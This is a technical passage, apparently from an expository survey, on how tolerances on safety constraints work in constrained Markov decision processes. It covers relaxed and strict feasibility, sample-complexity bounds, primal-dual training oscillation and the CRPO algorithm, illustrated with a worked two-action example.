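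A looser working threshold also makes the Slater constant positive when it would otherwise be 0. With a limit of 10 the constant is 0, but a solver that uses b′ = 9.5 has a constant of 0.5, so its multiplier is at most 20. Liu, Li and Yang explain that they need this shift to get a relaxed guarantee that does not depend on ζ. In their cost form, the looser threshold is b + τ and the stricter one is b − Δ.

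A trained policy can exceed its cost limit by more than the tolerance set inside the training program. In a simulated driving task with a cost limit of 0, *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an average cost of 1.8 with an internal tolerance of 0.0001, and 0.8 with no tolerance.

### Meeting the true limit with a stricter working threshold

If a method's shortfall has a known bound, the operators can correct for it in advance by raising the threshold. Suppose a method returns a policy whose V_c is at most e below the threshold it receives, as long as some policy can meet that threshold. With e = 0.5, setting b′ = 6 guarantees a V_c of at least 5.5, and raising b′ to 6.5 guarantees at least 6, which meets the true limit.

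Some policy must be able to reach b + e, so e can be at most ζ. With a limit of 6, ζ is 4, which leaves plenty of room. With a limit of 9.8, the working threshold would be 10.3, which no policy can reach.

The correction also lowers the reward, because the best policy for a threshold of 6.5 earns 6.1 instead of 6.4. A mixture of policies gives a general bound on this loss. The mixture follows the policy with the highest V_c in a fraction e/ζ of runs and π* in the rest, so its V_c is at least b + e and its reward is at least (1 − e/ζ) V*(b). The best reward therefore falls by at most (e/ζ) V*(b), which is never more than e/(ζ(1 − γ)). In the example, the bound is 0.8 and the actual loss is 0.3.

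In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025) prove both guarantees for the same algorithm, using a different working threshold for each. Let f be the larger of two errors, one in optimizing a reward between 0 and 1 and the other in estimating V_c. The table shows their result for b = 6 and f = 0.05.

| | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
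|---|---|---|
| Working threshold b′ | b − 2f = 5.9 | b + 4f = 6.2 |
| Guaranteed V_c | b − 6f = 5.7 | b = 6 |
| Guaranteed V_r | V*(b) − 4f = 6.2 | V*(b) − 16f/(ζ(1 − γ)) = 4.4 |

In both columns, V_c is at most 4f below the working threshold. The strict result requires f to be at most ζ/6, which is about 0.67 here. With a limit of 9.8, this maximum would be about 0.033, so an error of 0.05 would be too large. The guaranteed reward of 4.4 is very cautious, since the best policy for a threshold of 6.2 earns 6.28. But the formula correctly shows that requiring strict feasibility can greatly reduce the reward when ζ is small.

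The operators can also correct a shortfall afterwards by mixing in a safer policy, as Zuo and Stradi's agents do. If the solver returns p = 0.55, they can pick one ninth of the runs at random and be careful throughout those. This raises the average V_c to exactly 6 and lowers the average reward from 6.7 to 6.4. It works only if they know V_c accurately for both policies.

Tightening the limit in advance can sacrifice much more reward when the limit applies to every run instead of to an average. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose total cost must stay within a budget B throughout a run. Their algorithm may exceed the budget by ε, and giving it a budget of B − ε removes the violation. However, the best reward can drop suddenly as the budget shrinks. If the only valuable job costs exactly 1, an agent whose budget is cut from 1 to 0.99 earns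 nothing. In McMahan and Zhu's tests on small random problems, the difference in reward was slight, even in the worst of ten trials.

### Impossible limits and rare catastrophes

Suppose the operators set the limit at 10.2 by mistake. The highest possible V_c is 10, so no policy is feasible. The smallest tolerance that gives a nonempty relaxed set is 0.2, and the only policy in that set is to be careful at every step.

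The relaxed feasible set is well defined here, but the relaxed guarantee is not, because V*(10.2) would be the highest reward in an empty set, which leaves nothing to compare a policy's reward with. McMahan and Zhu define the optimal value as minus infinity when no policy is feasible, so under their convention every policy passes the reward test.

A tolerance can also hide the mistake. With τ = 0.5, a solver could return p = 0.97, which has a V_c of 9.7, and the operators might never learn that their limit was impossible. They should check feasibility separately. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) presents an algorithm with this check built in. It alternates between solving a version of the problem without the limits and moving the resulting occupancy measure to the nearest point that satisfies the limits. If no policy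 is feasible, the two steps can never reach the same point. The algorithm detects this and finds a policy that violates the limits as little as possible. Once the operators know that 10 is the maximum, they can change the stated limit to 10. V*(10) is 4, so the reward condition is defined again.

Tolerances need particular care when a limit is close to zero. Suppose the probability that a chemical plant explodes must be at most 0.001 per run. A tolerance of 0.01 raises the permitted probability to 0.011, eleven times the limit. Over a million runs, the expected number of explosions could rise from 1,000 to 11,000.

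A designer could easily choose this tolerance by accident. If the main reward ranges from 0 to 10, an error of 0.01 is a thousandth of the range and looks strict. But if the same ε bounds both the reward gap and the shortfall, the probability of an explosion can also exceed its limit by 0.01. With a separate tolerance of 0.0001 for the shortfall, the plant's probability of exploding could be at most 0.0011.

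At the other extreme, a tolerance can be so large that the limit has no effect. The relaxed guarantee of Vaswani and colleagues covers any ε up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the two-action example. With an ε of 6 or more, an agent that always takes the fast action satisfies the relaxed limit.

### Additive and relative tolerances

The tolerances so far have been additive, meaning they subtract a fixed amount from the threshold. A relative tolerance is a percentage of the threshold. McMahan and Zhu define both kinds for their budgets, as B + ε and B(1 + ε). The table compares them for two limits.

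| Original limit | Additive tolerance of 0.01 | Relative tolerance of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| V_c at least 6 | at least 5.99 | at least 5.4 |
| Probability of explosion at most 0.001 | at most 0.011 | at most 0.0011 |

A relative tolerance shrinks with the limit and doesn't depend on the units. If the operators halve the auxiliary reward and its threshold, a 10 percent tolerance still admits the same policies, but they would have to halve an additive tolerance too.

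However, the effect of a relative tolerance depends on how the designer writes the limit. A minimum of 6 for careful steps is equivalent to a maximum of 4 for fast steps. But a 10 percent tolerance lowers the minimum to 5.4, while it raises the maximum to 4.4, which corresponds to a V_c of 5.6. The difference is much larger for the plant. If the designer requires a probability of at least 0.999 that the plant does not explode, a relative tolerance of only 1 percent lowers this to about 0.989, which allows an explosion probability of about 0.011, again eleven times the original limit.

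Multiplying by a factor below 1 can also fail to relax a limit when the threshold is negative. In the lower-bound form, the plant's threshold is −0.001, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives −0.0009, which tightens the limit. McMahan and Zhu avoid this by including the sign of the budget in their formula. A relative tolerance has no effect on a threshold of zero, since any percentage of zero is zero. Designers who shift their auxiliary rewards to make every threshold zero therefore can't use relative tolerances.

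### Whether a relaxed limit is still a limit

A skeptic could argue that a relaxed limit is no limit at all:

1. A safety limit separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones.
2. A policy with V_c below b is therefore unacceptable.
3. Relaxed feasibility allows some policies with V_c below b.
4. Anyone who settles for relaxed feasibility is therefore willing to use an unacceptable policy, and the limit they actually enforce is b − τ.

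The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if its premises are. The first premise is most convincing when the limit comes from a law or a contract. A warehouse that promised an average of 40 orders a day has broken its promise if it averages 39. The premise is less convincing when a designer chose a round number as the threshold, because few people who picked 6 would say that 6 is safe and 5.99 is not.

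These safety limits apply to averages, so the harm grows steadily with the shortfall and doesn't jump at the threshold. A car that exactly meets a crash limit of 0.001 per trip still crashes on one trip in 1,000, and exceeding the limit by 0.00001 adds one crash in every 100,000 trips. Those crashes matter, but the steady growth in harm favors choosing τ by the harm it permits over banning tolerances altogether. Some researchers defend strict limits by pointing to the possible harm. Buckley and colleagues write that violations can be disastrous in healthcare or autonomous driving, and Ganguly and colleagues write that even a slight violation by a self-driving car can do serious harm. That is true of a single drive, but the limits don't constrain each drive separately.

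A tolerance does more than allow for bad luck. When a limit reduces the reward, a policy can get more reward by falling short of the limit, so the best policy in the relaxed set uses the whole tolerance. In the example, that policy is p = 0.55. Operators who allow a shortfall of 0.5 should therefore plan for a V_c of 5.5.

One common reply to the argument is to make the tolerance small, which requires more data or computation. This limits the harm, but premise 3 remains true for any tolerance above zero. Another common reply is to report the tolerance along with the limit and the measured V_c. People who rely on the system then know that the guaranteed level is 5.5, but that does not make 5.5 acceptable.

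The third reply, offsetting the tolerance in advance, is the only one that removes premise 3. If the method can fall short by 0.5 and the operators give it a working threshold of 6.5, the resulting policy meets the original limit of 6. The tolerance is then only a step in the calculation, and the operators accept less reward in exchange. This reply fails when there is too little room above the limit. With a limit of 10, no higher working threshold is attainable, so the operators must either find a method that returns exactly p = 1 or admit that they are enforcing a lower limit.

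## Tolerance for sampling error

With a limit of 10, the only feasible policy in the two-action example is to be careful at every step. Suppose the operators estimate this policy's auxiliary total from data and get 9.5. No policy reaches 10 under the estimates, so the estimated feasible set is empty. A solver would report that the limit is impossible, although the machine could meet it.

The example has only one state, so its transitions are known and an error like this could only come from a noisy measurement of carefulness. In larger models, such errors usually come from the transition probabilities. Consider a machine that earns an auxiliary reward of 1 at every step until it breaks, and 0 from then on. If it survives each step with probability 0.9, its discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.26. An operator who saw it survive 87 of 100 trials would calculate 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.87),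 or about 4.61. The error of 0.03 in the probability applies at every step, which makes the total wrong by 0.65. If the total must be at least 5, the operator would wrongly conclude that the machine violates its limit.

### Loosening or tightening the working threshold

Suppose the limit is 6 and every estimated V_c is within 0.2 of the true one. The solver picks the policy whose estimated V_c equals the working threshold b′, so the policy's true V_c can be up to 0.2 above or below b′. The table shows the policy's true values for three working thresholds.

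| b′ | Estimates 0.2 too high | Estimates exact | Estimates 0.2 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | V_c = 5.6, V_r = 6.64 | V_c = 5.8, V_r = 6.52 | V_c = 6.0, V_r = 6.40 |
| 6.0 | V_c = 5.8, V_r = 6.52 | V_c = 6.0, V_r = 6.40 | V_c = 6.2, V_r = 6.28 |
| 6.2 | V_c = 6.0, V_r = 6.40 | V_c = 6.2, V_r = 6.28 | V_c = 6.4, V_r = 6.16 |

The operators cannot know which column applies. If they leave the working threshold at 6, the policy may miss the limit by 0.2 or earn 0.12 less than the optimum of 6.4.

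Loosening the threshold to 5.8 keeps the reward from falling below 6.4, because the optimal constrained policy always looks feasible. The true V_c is at least 5.6 in every case. With exact estimates, the solver returns p = 0.58.

Tightening the threshold to 6.2 keeps the true V_c at or above 6 in every case. With exact estimates, the solver returns p = 0.62, which earns a reward of 6.28, but estimation error can reduce the reward to 6.16.

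If the limit is a minimum of 10 and the careful policy is estimated at 9.5, lowering the threshold by 0.5 makes the policy feasible again. Raising the threshold would increase the shortfall.

### The estimated model and its errors

Vaswani and colleagues work out how much data each remedy needs when the agent has a simulator. Their method has three steps:

1. For every state and action, draw N next states from the simulator. With S states and A actions, this takes N × S × A samples.
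2. Estimate the transition probabilities from these samples, and add a tiny random amount to each main reward.
3. Solve the estimated constrained problem with the working threshold b′ in place of b.

The agent is assumed to know both reward functions already, since learning rewards is easier than learning transitions. The solver, treated here as a black box, returns a mixture policy that is nearly optimal in the estimated model.

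For relaxed feasibility, the proof splits the difference between the true rewards of this policy and π* into four errors, each of which may be at most a quarter of the allowed gap ε. Strict feasibility adds a fifth error to these four.

| Source of error | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Random amounts added to the rewards | ε/4 | ε/5 |
| Solver stops short of the exact optimum | ε/4 | at most ε/5 |
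| Estimated reward of π* is wrong | ε/4 | ε/5 |
| Estimated reward of the returned policy is wrong | ε/4 | ε/5 |
| Working threshold is stricter than the limit | none | at most ε/5 |

The last error comes from tightening the constraint threshold from b to b + Δ. If every estimated V_c is within Δ of the truth, the estimated V_c of π* could be as low as b − Δ, so π* is certain to satisfy the estimated constraint only if the threshold is b − Δ or lower. The proof therefore compares the best estimated reward at b − Δ with the best at b + Δ. These thresholds are 2Δ apart, so the rewards differ by at most 2Δλ, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier at the stricter threshold. In the two-action example, Δ = 0.2 and λ = 0.6 give 0.24, which is exactly the drop from 6.4 to 6.16.

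The error in the returned policy's estimate is the hardest to bound. Standard statistics apply to a policy chosen in advance, such as π*. But the solver chooses its policy because it looks good in the data, so the estimates for that policy tend to be too high. If 100 policies all have a true V_c of 5.9, for example, some will appear to reach 6 by chance, and a solver with a threshold of 6 will choose among those.

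Vaswani and colleagues handle this by building, for each state and action, copies of the estimated model that ignore the samples for that pair. They show that every policy the solver uses is also the best policy in one of a limited number of these copies. Because the ignored samples did not influence the choice of policy, they can serve as fresh evidence. This argument works only if every state has a clear best action, and the random amounts added to the rewards make ties unlikely.

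The argument also depends on the solver the paper uses. For an arbitrary solver, the paper mentions a bound that grows with S²A instead of SA. In a model with 1,000 states, S²A is 1,000 times as large as SA.

### How many samples each guarantee takes

With N samples for each state and action, the error e in an estimated value is at most about

e ≈ 1/√(N(1 − γ)³),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Reaching a given error therefore takes about 1/((1 − γ)³e²) samples per pair, and halving the error takes four times as many.

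For relaxed feasibility, e can be a fixed fraction of ε. The total number of samples is then about

SA/((1 − γ)³ε²).

An ordinary MDP, with no safety limit, requires the same number of samples. It is also a special case of a constrained MDP, one whose limit every policy meets, so no algorithm can do substantially better in general. If the operators accept a shortfall of up to ε, adding a safety limit does not make learning harder, as measured by the number of samples required.

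Strict feasibility requires smaller errors. The margin Δ has to cover the error in V_c, but it can cost up to 2Δλ in reward, and λ can be as large as about 1/(ζ(1 − γ)). To keep the cost within ε, Δ and the error have to be about ε(1 − γ)ζ. Putting this in place of ε in the relaxed bound gives

SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²).

The strict bound is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)², where (1 − γ)ζ is the room above the limit as a fraction of V_c's range, which runs from 0 to 1/(1 − γ). The table shows this factor for the two-action example with γ = 0.9.

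| Limit b | ζ | Room as a share of the range | Strict samples per relaxed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 40% | 6.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 100 |
| 9.6 | 0.4 | 4% | 625 |

As the limit approaches 10, the factor grows without bound.

Operators who dislike a shortfall of 0.5 could keep the relaxed guarantee and reduce ε from 0.5 to 0.05, which takes 100 times as many samples. With a limit of 6, they could instead ask for strict feasibility with ε = 0.5, which removes the shortfall and takes only 6.25 times as many. The relaxed guarantee with ε = 0.05 also brings the reward within 0.05 of the optimum, but they may not need that. With a limit of 9.6, strict feasibility with ε = 0.5 takes more samples than the relaxed guarantee with ε = 0.05.

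These bounds are useful for comparing problems but not for planning how much data to collect. In the relaxed proof, the number of samples per pair includes a constant of 64 × 72 = 4,608, multiplied by a logarithm. Both guarantees allow a small probability of failure δ and depend on it through log(1/δ), which only doubles when δ is reduced from 1 percent to 0.01 percent.

### Why strict feasibility needs more data

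Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples strict feasibility requires, and it matches the strict upper bound apart from constants and logarithmic factors. This shows that strict feasibility is harder, which the upper bound alone could not, since a better algorithm might have needed fewer samples.

They explain the idea with a choice between two options. One earns the highest possible reward of 1/(1 − γ) and falls short of the threshold by ζ, while the other earns nothing and exceeds the threshold by ζ. The best policy chooses each with equal probability. The machine that can work behind a guard or stand idle is an example. With a threshold of 9.5, guarded work has V_r = 10 and V_c = 9, idling has V_r = 0 and V_c = 10, and ζ is 0.5.

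Suppose the operators estimate the V_c of idling as 9.9 instead of 10. According to the estimates, the machine then has to stand idle 55.6 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, and its main reward falls from 5 to 4.44, a loss of 0.56 from an error of 0.1 in the auxiliary total. In a version of the same choice with ζ = 4, that error would lower the reward by only 0.06.

An estimation error can also make the machine violate the limit. If the estimated V_c of guarded work is 9.1 instead of 9, the machine stands idle only 44.4 percent of the time and its true V_c is 9.44. To prevent this without losing more than ε in reward, a strict algorithm must estimate the auxiliary totals to within about ε(1 − γ)ζ, which is 0.025 for this machine when ε = 0.5.

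The formal proof uses a family of SA + 1 constrained MDPs. From the starting state, the agent can reach any of S + 1 branches. In each branch, it can go to a state that gives main reward for as long as it stays there, or to one that gives only auxiliary reward. The models differ only in one probability, which determines how long one action keeps the agent in the state with the main reward.

This difference changes the values of the actions by only about ε(1 − γ)ζ. Without a limit, a learner that aims for an error of ε could ignore it. With the limit, the better action also earns slightly more auxiliary reward, so the agent can take it more often, and the difference in total reward grows to about ε. The learner must therefore test all SA state-action pairs precisely enough to detect the smaller difference in action values. The result holds for small ε and for discount factors close to 1.

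Such a lower bound applies to the hardest problems with a given ζ, and many problems are easier. In the two-action example with a limit of 9.6 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives a required error of about 0.02. But the multiplier is only 0.6, so an error of 0.2 is enough, which takes about a hundredth of the data. The working threshold is then 9.8, which the careful policy still reaches in the estimates, and the loss of reward is at most 0.24.

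### Finding out how much room there is

Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm uses ζ to set its margin, but the operators may not know ζ. They can estimate it by estimating the largest attainable V_c from samples and subtracting b. They start with a few samples and collect more until the estimated difference is at least nine times the possible error. The estimate is then within 20 percent of the true ζ.

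This takes about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) samples, which is never more than the strict bound, apart from constants and logarithms. If ζ is 0, the distance never becomes large compared with the error, and the procedure does not stop. The stopping rule uses the absolute distance, so it stops for an impossible limit of 11 as well as for a feasible limit of 9. The operators therefore need to check whether the estimated maximum is above or below the limit.

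### More limits, larger models and long-run averages

Later papers find the same gap between the two guarantees in other kinds of models. Buckley and colleagues extend the method to m limits. Their ζ is the largest margin by which a single policy can exceed all the thresholds, and the method works with any known lower bound on it. Relaxed feasibility takes about m times as many samples as with one limit, and strict feasibility takes about m³ times as many for the same ζ.

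An added limit can also reduce ζ. The sales department's minimum of 2 for fast steps shrinks the room from 4 to 1, and strict feasibility then takes 400 times as many samples as relaxed feasibility, up from 6.25 times.

The factor of m³ may come from the proof rather than the problem. The solver uses one rounded Lagrange multiplier for each limit, and the proof has to cover every combination of them. Buckley and colleagues suspect that m³ can be improved, because Bai and colleagues had already published a strict bound in 2022 that grows only in proportion to m, although it depends more heavily on the discount factor.

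Bounds that grow with SA are of little use when a model has millions of states. Liu, Yang and Vaswani study linear models, where d known features describe each pair of a state and an action, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The agent then only has to sample a small set of representative pairs, roughly d of them. The bounds are

- d²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) for relaxed feasibility
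- and d²/((1 − γ)⁶ζ²ε²) for strict feasibility.

With γ = 0.9, a million state-action pairs and 50 features, the relaxed bound is 40 times smaller than the one for a model without features. This saving depends on the features describing the model well enough. The relaxed bound is still 1/(1 − γ) times the known minimum for linear models without safety limits. Liu, Yang and Vaswani conjecture that the dependence on ζ is the best possible.

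Long-run averages have no discount factor, so *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* expresses its bounds in terms of W, the sum of two other quantities. One measures how much the starting state can affect the total reward, and the other is the expected time until the process settles into the states it keeps returning to. Relaxed feasibility takes about SAW/ε² samples and strict feasibility about SAW/(ζ²ε²). The upper bounds also assume a condition on how much the values vary.

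Here ζ is an average per step, between 0 and 1. In the two-action example, a policy can be careful all the time but needs to be careful only 60 percent of the time, so ζ is 0.4 and the factor is 1/0.4² = 6.25, as before. The paper also proves that the factor of 1/ζ² is unavoidable, though part of its lower bound applies only to methods that sample every pair equally often.

Strict feasibility also allows less error from solving a discounted problem instead of the original one, so the algorithm needs a discount factor closer to 1. With ε = 0.1, W = 10 and ζ = 0.4, the relaxed version uses γ = 0.999375 and the strict version about 0.99997.

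### Learning without a simulator

An agent without a simulator can't choose which state to sample, so it has to reach a rare state before it can learn about it. For agents that learn from repeated episodes of H steps, Liu, Li and Yang show that relaxed feasibility takes about SAH³/ε² episodes and strict feasibility about SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²). H corresponds to 1/(1 − γ) in the discounted bounds.

The agent adds a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it has rarely tried and subtracts a bonus from their estimated cost. This encourages exploration but makes policies look safer than they are. For strict feasibility, the agent compensates with a tighter working limit. Suppose an episode has ten steps and an average of at most four may be fast, so ζ is 4. With ε = 0.5, the working limit is 4.25 for relaxed feasibility and 3.9 for strict feasibility.

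The lower bound for simulators also applies in this setting, because a simulator can generate whole episodes on which to run an online learner. If an online learner could beat the bound, running it on a simulator would beat the bound too, which is impossible. Liu, Li and Yang conclude that learning online is no harder than learning from a simulator, in terms of the order of the bounds.

An online learner makes its mistakes in the real environment, where they can cause harm that simulated mistakes would not. The strict guarantee covers the policy the algorithm returns, which is a mixture of all the policies it used during training, so the training episodes also meet the limit on average. Individual episodes can still exceed the limit, because cautious episodes later can offset early violations. A company that trains a delivery robot this way could satisfy the guarantee even if most of the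 robot's collisions happened in the first month.

### When the threshold is also an estimate

The operators so far use a known threshold and estimated values. In Zuo and He's model, the agent has to estimate the threshold too. Each time it takes an action, it observes a noisy reading of every threshold, and it averages the readings from the latest share of the episodes so far. If that share is half, the agent uses the latest 500 episodes after 1,000 and the latest 5,000 after 10,000. Old readings gradually drop out, which helps when conditions change, while the number of readings in the average keeps growing.

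For the earlier estimate of 6.1 with a possible error of 0.3, and with exact values of V_c, the agent can choose between these thresholds:

| Threshold used | p | V_r |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, 6.4 | 0.64 | 6.16 |
| Halfway between, 6.1 | 0.61 | 6.34 |
| Optimistic, 5.8 | 0.58 | 6.52 |

If the estimates of V_c can also be wrong by 0.2, the operators have to add both errors. The working threshold that guarantees the true limit is then 6.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 6.6, and the reward falls to 6.04.

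Zuo and He prove that, whichever threshold the agent uses, the total loss of reward and the total shortfall over T episodes both grow no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. The bounds on the per-episode averages therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√T. Other algorithms achieve the same rate with known thresholds. The guarantee is weaker than strict feasibility because it allows some total shortfall even with pessimistic thresholds.

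They also conclude that pessimistic thresholds lead to fewer violations but lose more reward, and suggest blending them with optimistic thresholds to adjust the balance. This conclusion is plausible, and the table shows it for a fixed error, but their bounds clearly support only the claim about reward. With several limits, one term in the bound on violations is larger for pessimistic thresholds than for optimistic ones. Since these are upper bounds, pessimistic thresholds could still lead to fewer actual violations.

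The assumption of repeated noisy readings suits some thresholds better than others. It makes sense for Zuo and He's example of bad weather, where the safe limits for avoiding collisions are unclear. It suits their example of unfamiliar traffic laws less well, because a speed limit is a fixed number that the car's designers can look up. A car that had to learn the limit from experience might break the law many times first.

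Pessimistic thresholds can also recreate the problem of an empty feasible set. After only a few readings, the possible error can be as large as the whole range of values. If the estimate is 6.1 and the error could be 5, the pessimistic threshold is 11.1, which no policy can reach. Zuo and He assume that some policy exceeds every pessimistic threshold, but early in learning there may be no such policy.

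## Tolerance during training

A training program can miss a safety limit even if it has a perfect model and no sampling error. It changes the policy over many rounds, and the policy it has when the operators stop it may violate the limit. With the most common training method, the policies can also meet a limit on average while many of them violate it badly.

### The primal-dual loop

Most constrained training programs adapt λ as they go, by alternating between two steps:

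1. With λ fixed, find the policy with the highest V_r + λV_c, or at least improve the current policy by this measure.
2. Measure the new policy's V_c and change λ by the step size times b − V_c. If this would make λ negative, set it to 0.

In optimization, the policy is the primal variable and λ the dual variable, so researchers call this primal-dual training.

In the two-action example, suppose the step size is 0.05, λ starts at 0.05, and the program finds the best policy in every round. As before, the best policy is to always be fast when λ is below 0.6 and always be careful when it is above. A fast round falls short of the threshold by 6 and raises λ by 0.3, while a careful round exceeds it by 4 and lowers λ by 0.2.

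| Round | λ | Best policy | V_c | V_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | always fast | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.35 | always fast | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.65 | always careful | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.45 | always fast | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.75 | always careful | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.55 | always fast | 0 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.85 | always careful | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.65 | always careful | 10 | 4 |

Round 8 has the same λ as round 3, so the policies from rounds 3 to 7 (careful, fast, careful, fast, careful) repeat forever. Over one cycle, V_c averages 6 and V_r averages 6.4, which are the values of the optimal constrained policy, but no policy in the cycle has these values.

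A smaller step size does not stop the policy from switching between always fast and always careful. With a step size of 0.005, λ ends up between 0.58 and 0.63, but the switching continues.

Each round's policy is called an iterate. An average-iterate guarantee applies to the mixture of all the iterates, while a last-iterate guarantee applies only to the final policy. The average-iterate guarantee is easy to prove here. As long as λ stays positive, λ's total change is the step size times the sum of all the shortfalls, counting surpluses as negative. Since λ never rises above 0.85, that sum is at most (0.85 − 0.05)/0.05 = 16, so the average shortfall over T rounds is at most 16/T. After 102 rounds (the first two plus 20 cycles), the mixture has V_c of about 5.88 and V_r of about 6.47.

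However, mixtures are awkward to use. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that operators would have to store the policy from every round. People normally keep only the final policy, which the average-iterate guarantee does not cover.

### Violations that cancel and violations that add up

The same distinction affects how researchers measure violations during training. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) contrasts two measures. The older one adds up b − V_c over all rounds, so a surplus in one round cancels a shortfall in another. The stricter one, called strong violation, adds up only the shortfalls. Strong regret similarly adds up the reward lost in rounds that earn less than the optimum, without subtracting the gains from other rounds.

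Over 100 cycles of the example (500 rounds), the violations cancel to 0. The strong violation is 1,200 because 200 fast rounds each fall short by 6. The strong regret is 720 because 300 careful rounds each lose 2.4.

Zuo and colleagues argue for using the strong measure when later caution cannot undo earlier harm. In a power grid, mechanical or thermal stress can build up over repeated violations, and in automated anesthesia, a few severe errors can permanently injure a patient. The choice of measure matters less when training takes place in a simulator, where only the final policy counts.

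### Getting a last policy that meets the limit

The loop oscillates because the best policy jumps from one extreme to the other at λ = 0.6. A common remedy is entropy regularization, which adds a small bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus is a weight κ times the policy's entropy, a measure that is 0 for a deterministic policy and highest when all actions are equally likely. In the two-action example, the best policy for a given λ then has

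p = 1 / (1 + e^((0.6 − λ)/κ)),

which rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as λ increases. With κ = 0.1 and the same step size and starting point as before, V_c in the first six rounds is 0.04, 0.74, 5.27, 6.16, 5.97 and 6.01. The loop settles at p = 0.6 and λ ≈ 0.64, so the last policy is the optimal constrained policy.

In larger models the bonus distorts the solution, so κ must be small for the answer to be accurate. But a small κ makes the response to λ steep again. In the example, a step size of 0.05 causes oscillation when κ is below 0.06. Accurate answers therefore require smaller steps, which means more rounds.

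Lu and colleagues add a second kind of regularization, which also pulls λ slightly toward 0 in every round. With a pull of strength ν, λ stops changing when V_c is νλ below the threshold. In the example, ν = 0.01 gives a shortfall of about 0.006. The second regularization makes the loop converge faster, but the last policy may then miss the limit slightly. Lu and colleagues prove relaxed feasibility for a single policy, with a reward gap and a shortfall both proportional to ε.

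The number of policy updates this takes depends on how thoroughly the program improves the policy between changes to λ. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Policy work between changes of λ | Total policy updates | Increase if ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the regularized problem accurately | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| One update | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| One update, after solving the first round accurately | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times |

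The last row shows the fastest rate so far for a simple primal-dual loop that does not require every state to be a possible starting state. An earlier method that also avoided this requirement needed about 1/ε¹⁰ updates and worked only for runs of fixed length. The main theorems assume the program can compute every policy's values exactly, so sampling error would increase these numbers.

One of Lu and colleagues' tests is close to the two-action example. The main rewards are 1 and 0, the auxiliary rewards are 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.7. Over 1,000 rounds, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while theirs approached the optimal policy of taking the second action 70 percent of the time. In further tests on models with 21 and 25 states, they chose the settings for each method that gave the final policy with the smallest reward gap, counting only policies that fell short of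 the threshold by at most 0.001, so the comparison allowed small violations.

Zuo and colleagues study the harder case in which the agent must learn the model while it acts. They combine regularization with a safety margin, setting the working threshold above the true one and lowering it as the agent learns. In episode t, the margin is proportional to 1/t^(1/6), up to logarithmic factors. Estimation and optimization errors shrink at least as fast, so the margin eventually covers them and the policies stop violating the limit. The total strong violation therefore stays nearly constant however long training lasts. In earlier methods with a last-iterate guarantee, it grew almost in proportion to the number of episodes T, as T^(6/7) or T^0.93.

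The safety margins reduce the agent's reward. Over T episodes they add up to about T^(5/6), and so does the strong regret. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks only as 1/T^(1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. Strong regret grows more slowly, as √T, for methods whose guarantees cover only the average of their policies.

A nearly constant violation bound can still be large, because the proof allows the greatest possible violation in every episode until the margin has fallen to half the Slater constant. The theoretical margin was also too conservative to use, so Zuo and colleagues multiplied it by 0.00001 in their experiments. With this smaller margin, their method kept violations near zero on random models with 20 states and 5 actions, while two other primal-dual methods oscillated. This is good evidence that the regularized loop works with a very small margin, but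 little evidence about the margin in the theorem.

### CRPO: training without a multiplier

Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, drop the multiplier and build a tolerance into the training loop instead. CRPO stands for constraint-rectified policy optimization. It uses the cost form, with a limit d_i on each cost, and works as follows:

1. Start with any policy, feasible or not, and an empty list of tolerated policies.
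2. In each of T rounds, estimate how good every action is under the current policy, once for the reward and once for each cost.
3. Combine these estimates into an estimated total for each cost.
4. If every estimated total is at most d_i + η, where η is the tolerance, add the current policy to the list and take one step that increases the reward.
5. Otherwise, choose any cost that exceeds its limit by more than η and take one step that reduces it, ignoring the reward.
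6. After the last round, return a policy drawn at random from the list.

Any standard method of improving a policy can supply the steps, because each step deals with only one reward or cost at a time.

In the two-action example with η = 0.5, CRPO tolerates policies with a V_c of at least 5.5. Suppose it starts at p = 0.5, and each safety step multiplies the odds of careful against fast by about 1.105, while each reward step multiplies them by about 0.942. Three safety steps raise p to 0.574, which puts the first policy on the list. CRPO then repeats a pattern of eight rounds, five with reward steps and three with safety steps. The policies on the list have a V_c between 5.55 and 5.74 and an average reward of 6.61.

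CRPO also outputs a randomly drawn policy, but every policy it can draw is within 0.5 of the threshold, apart from estimation error, while the primal-dual loop's mixture contains policies that miss it by 6. CRPO earns more than the optimum of 6.4 because it uses part of its tolerance.

### Why CRPO's tolerance shrinks with the square root of T

The theorem sets the tolerance η in proportion to 1/√T, and the proof tracks how far the current policy is from the optimal constrained policy π*. CRPO takes a safety step only when the current policy exceeds some limit by more than η. Since π* meets that limit, reducing the cost moves the policy toward π*. With step size α, each safety step brings the policy closer by at least about αη, minus an overshoot of order α².

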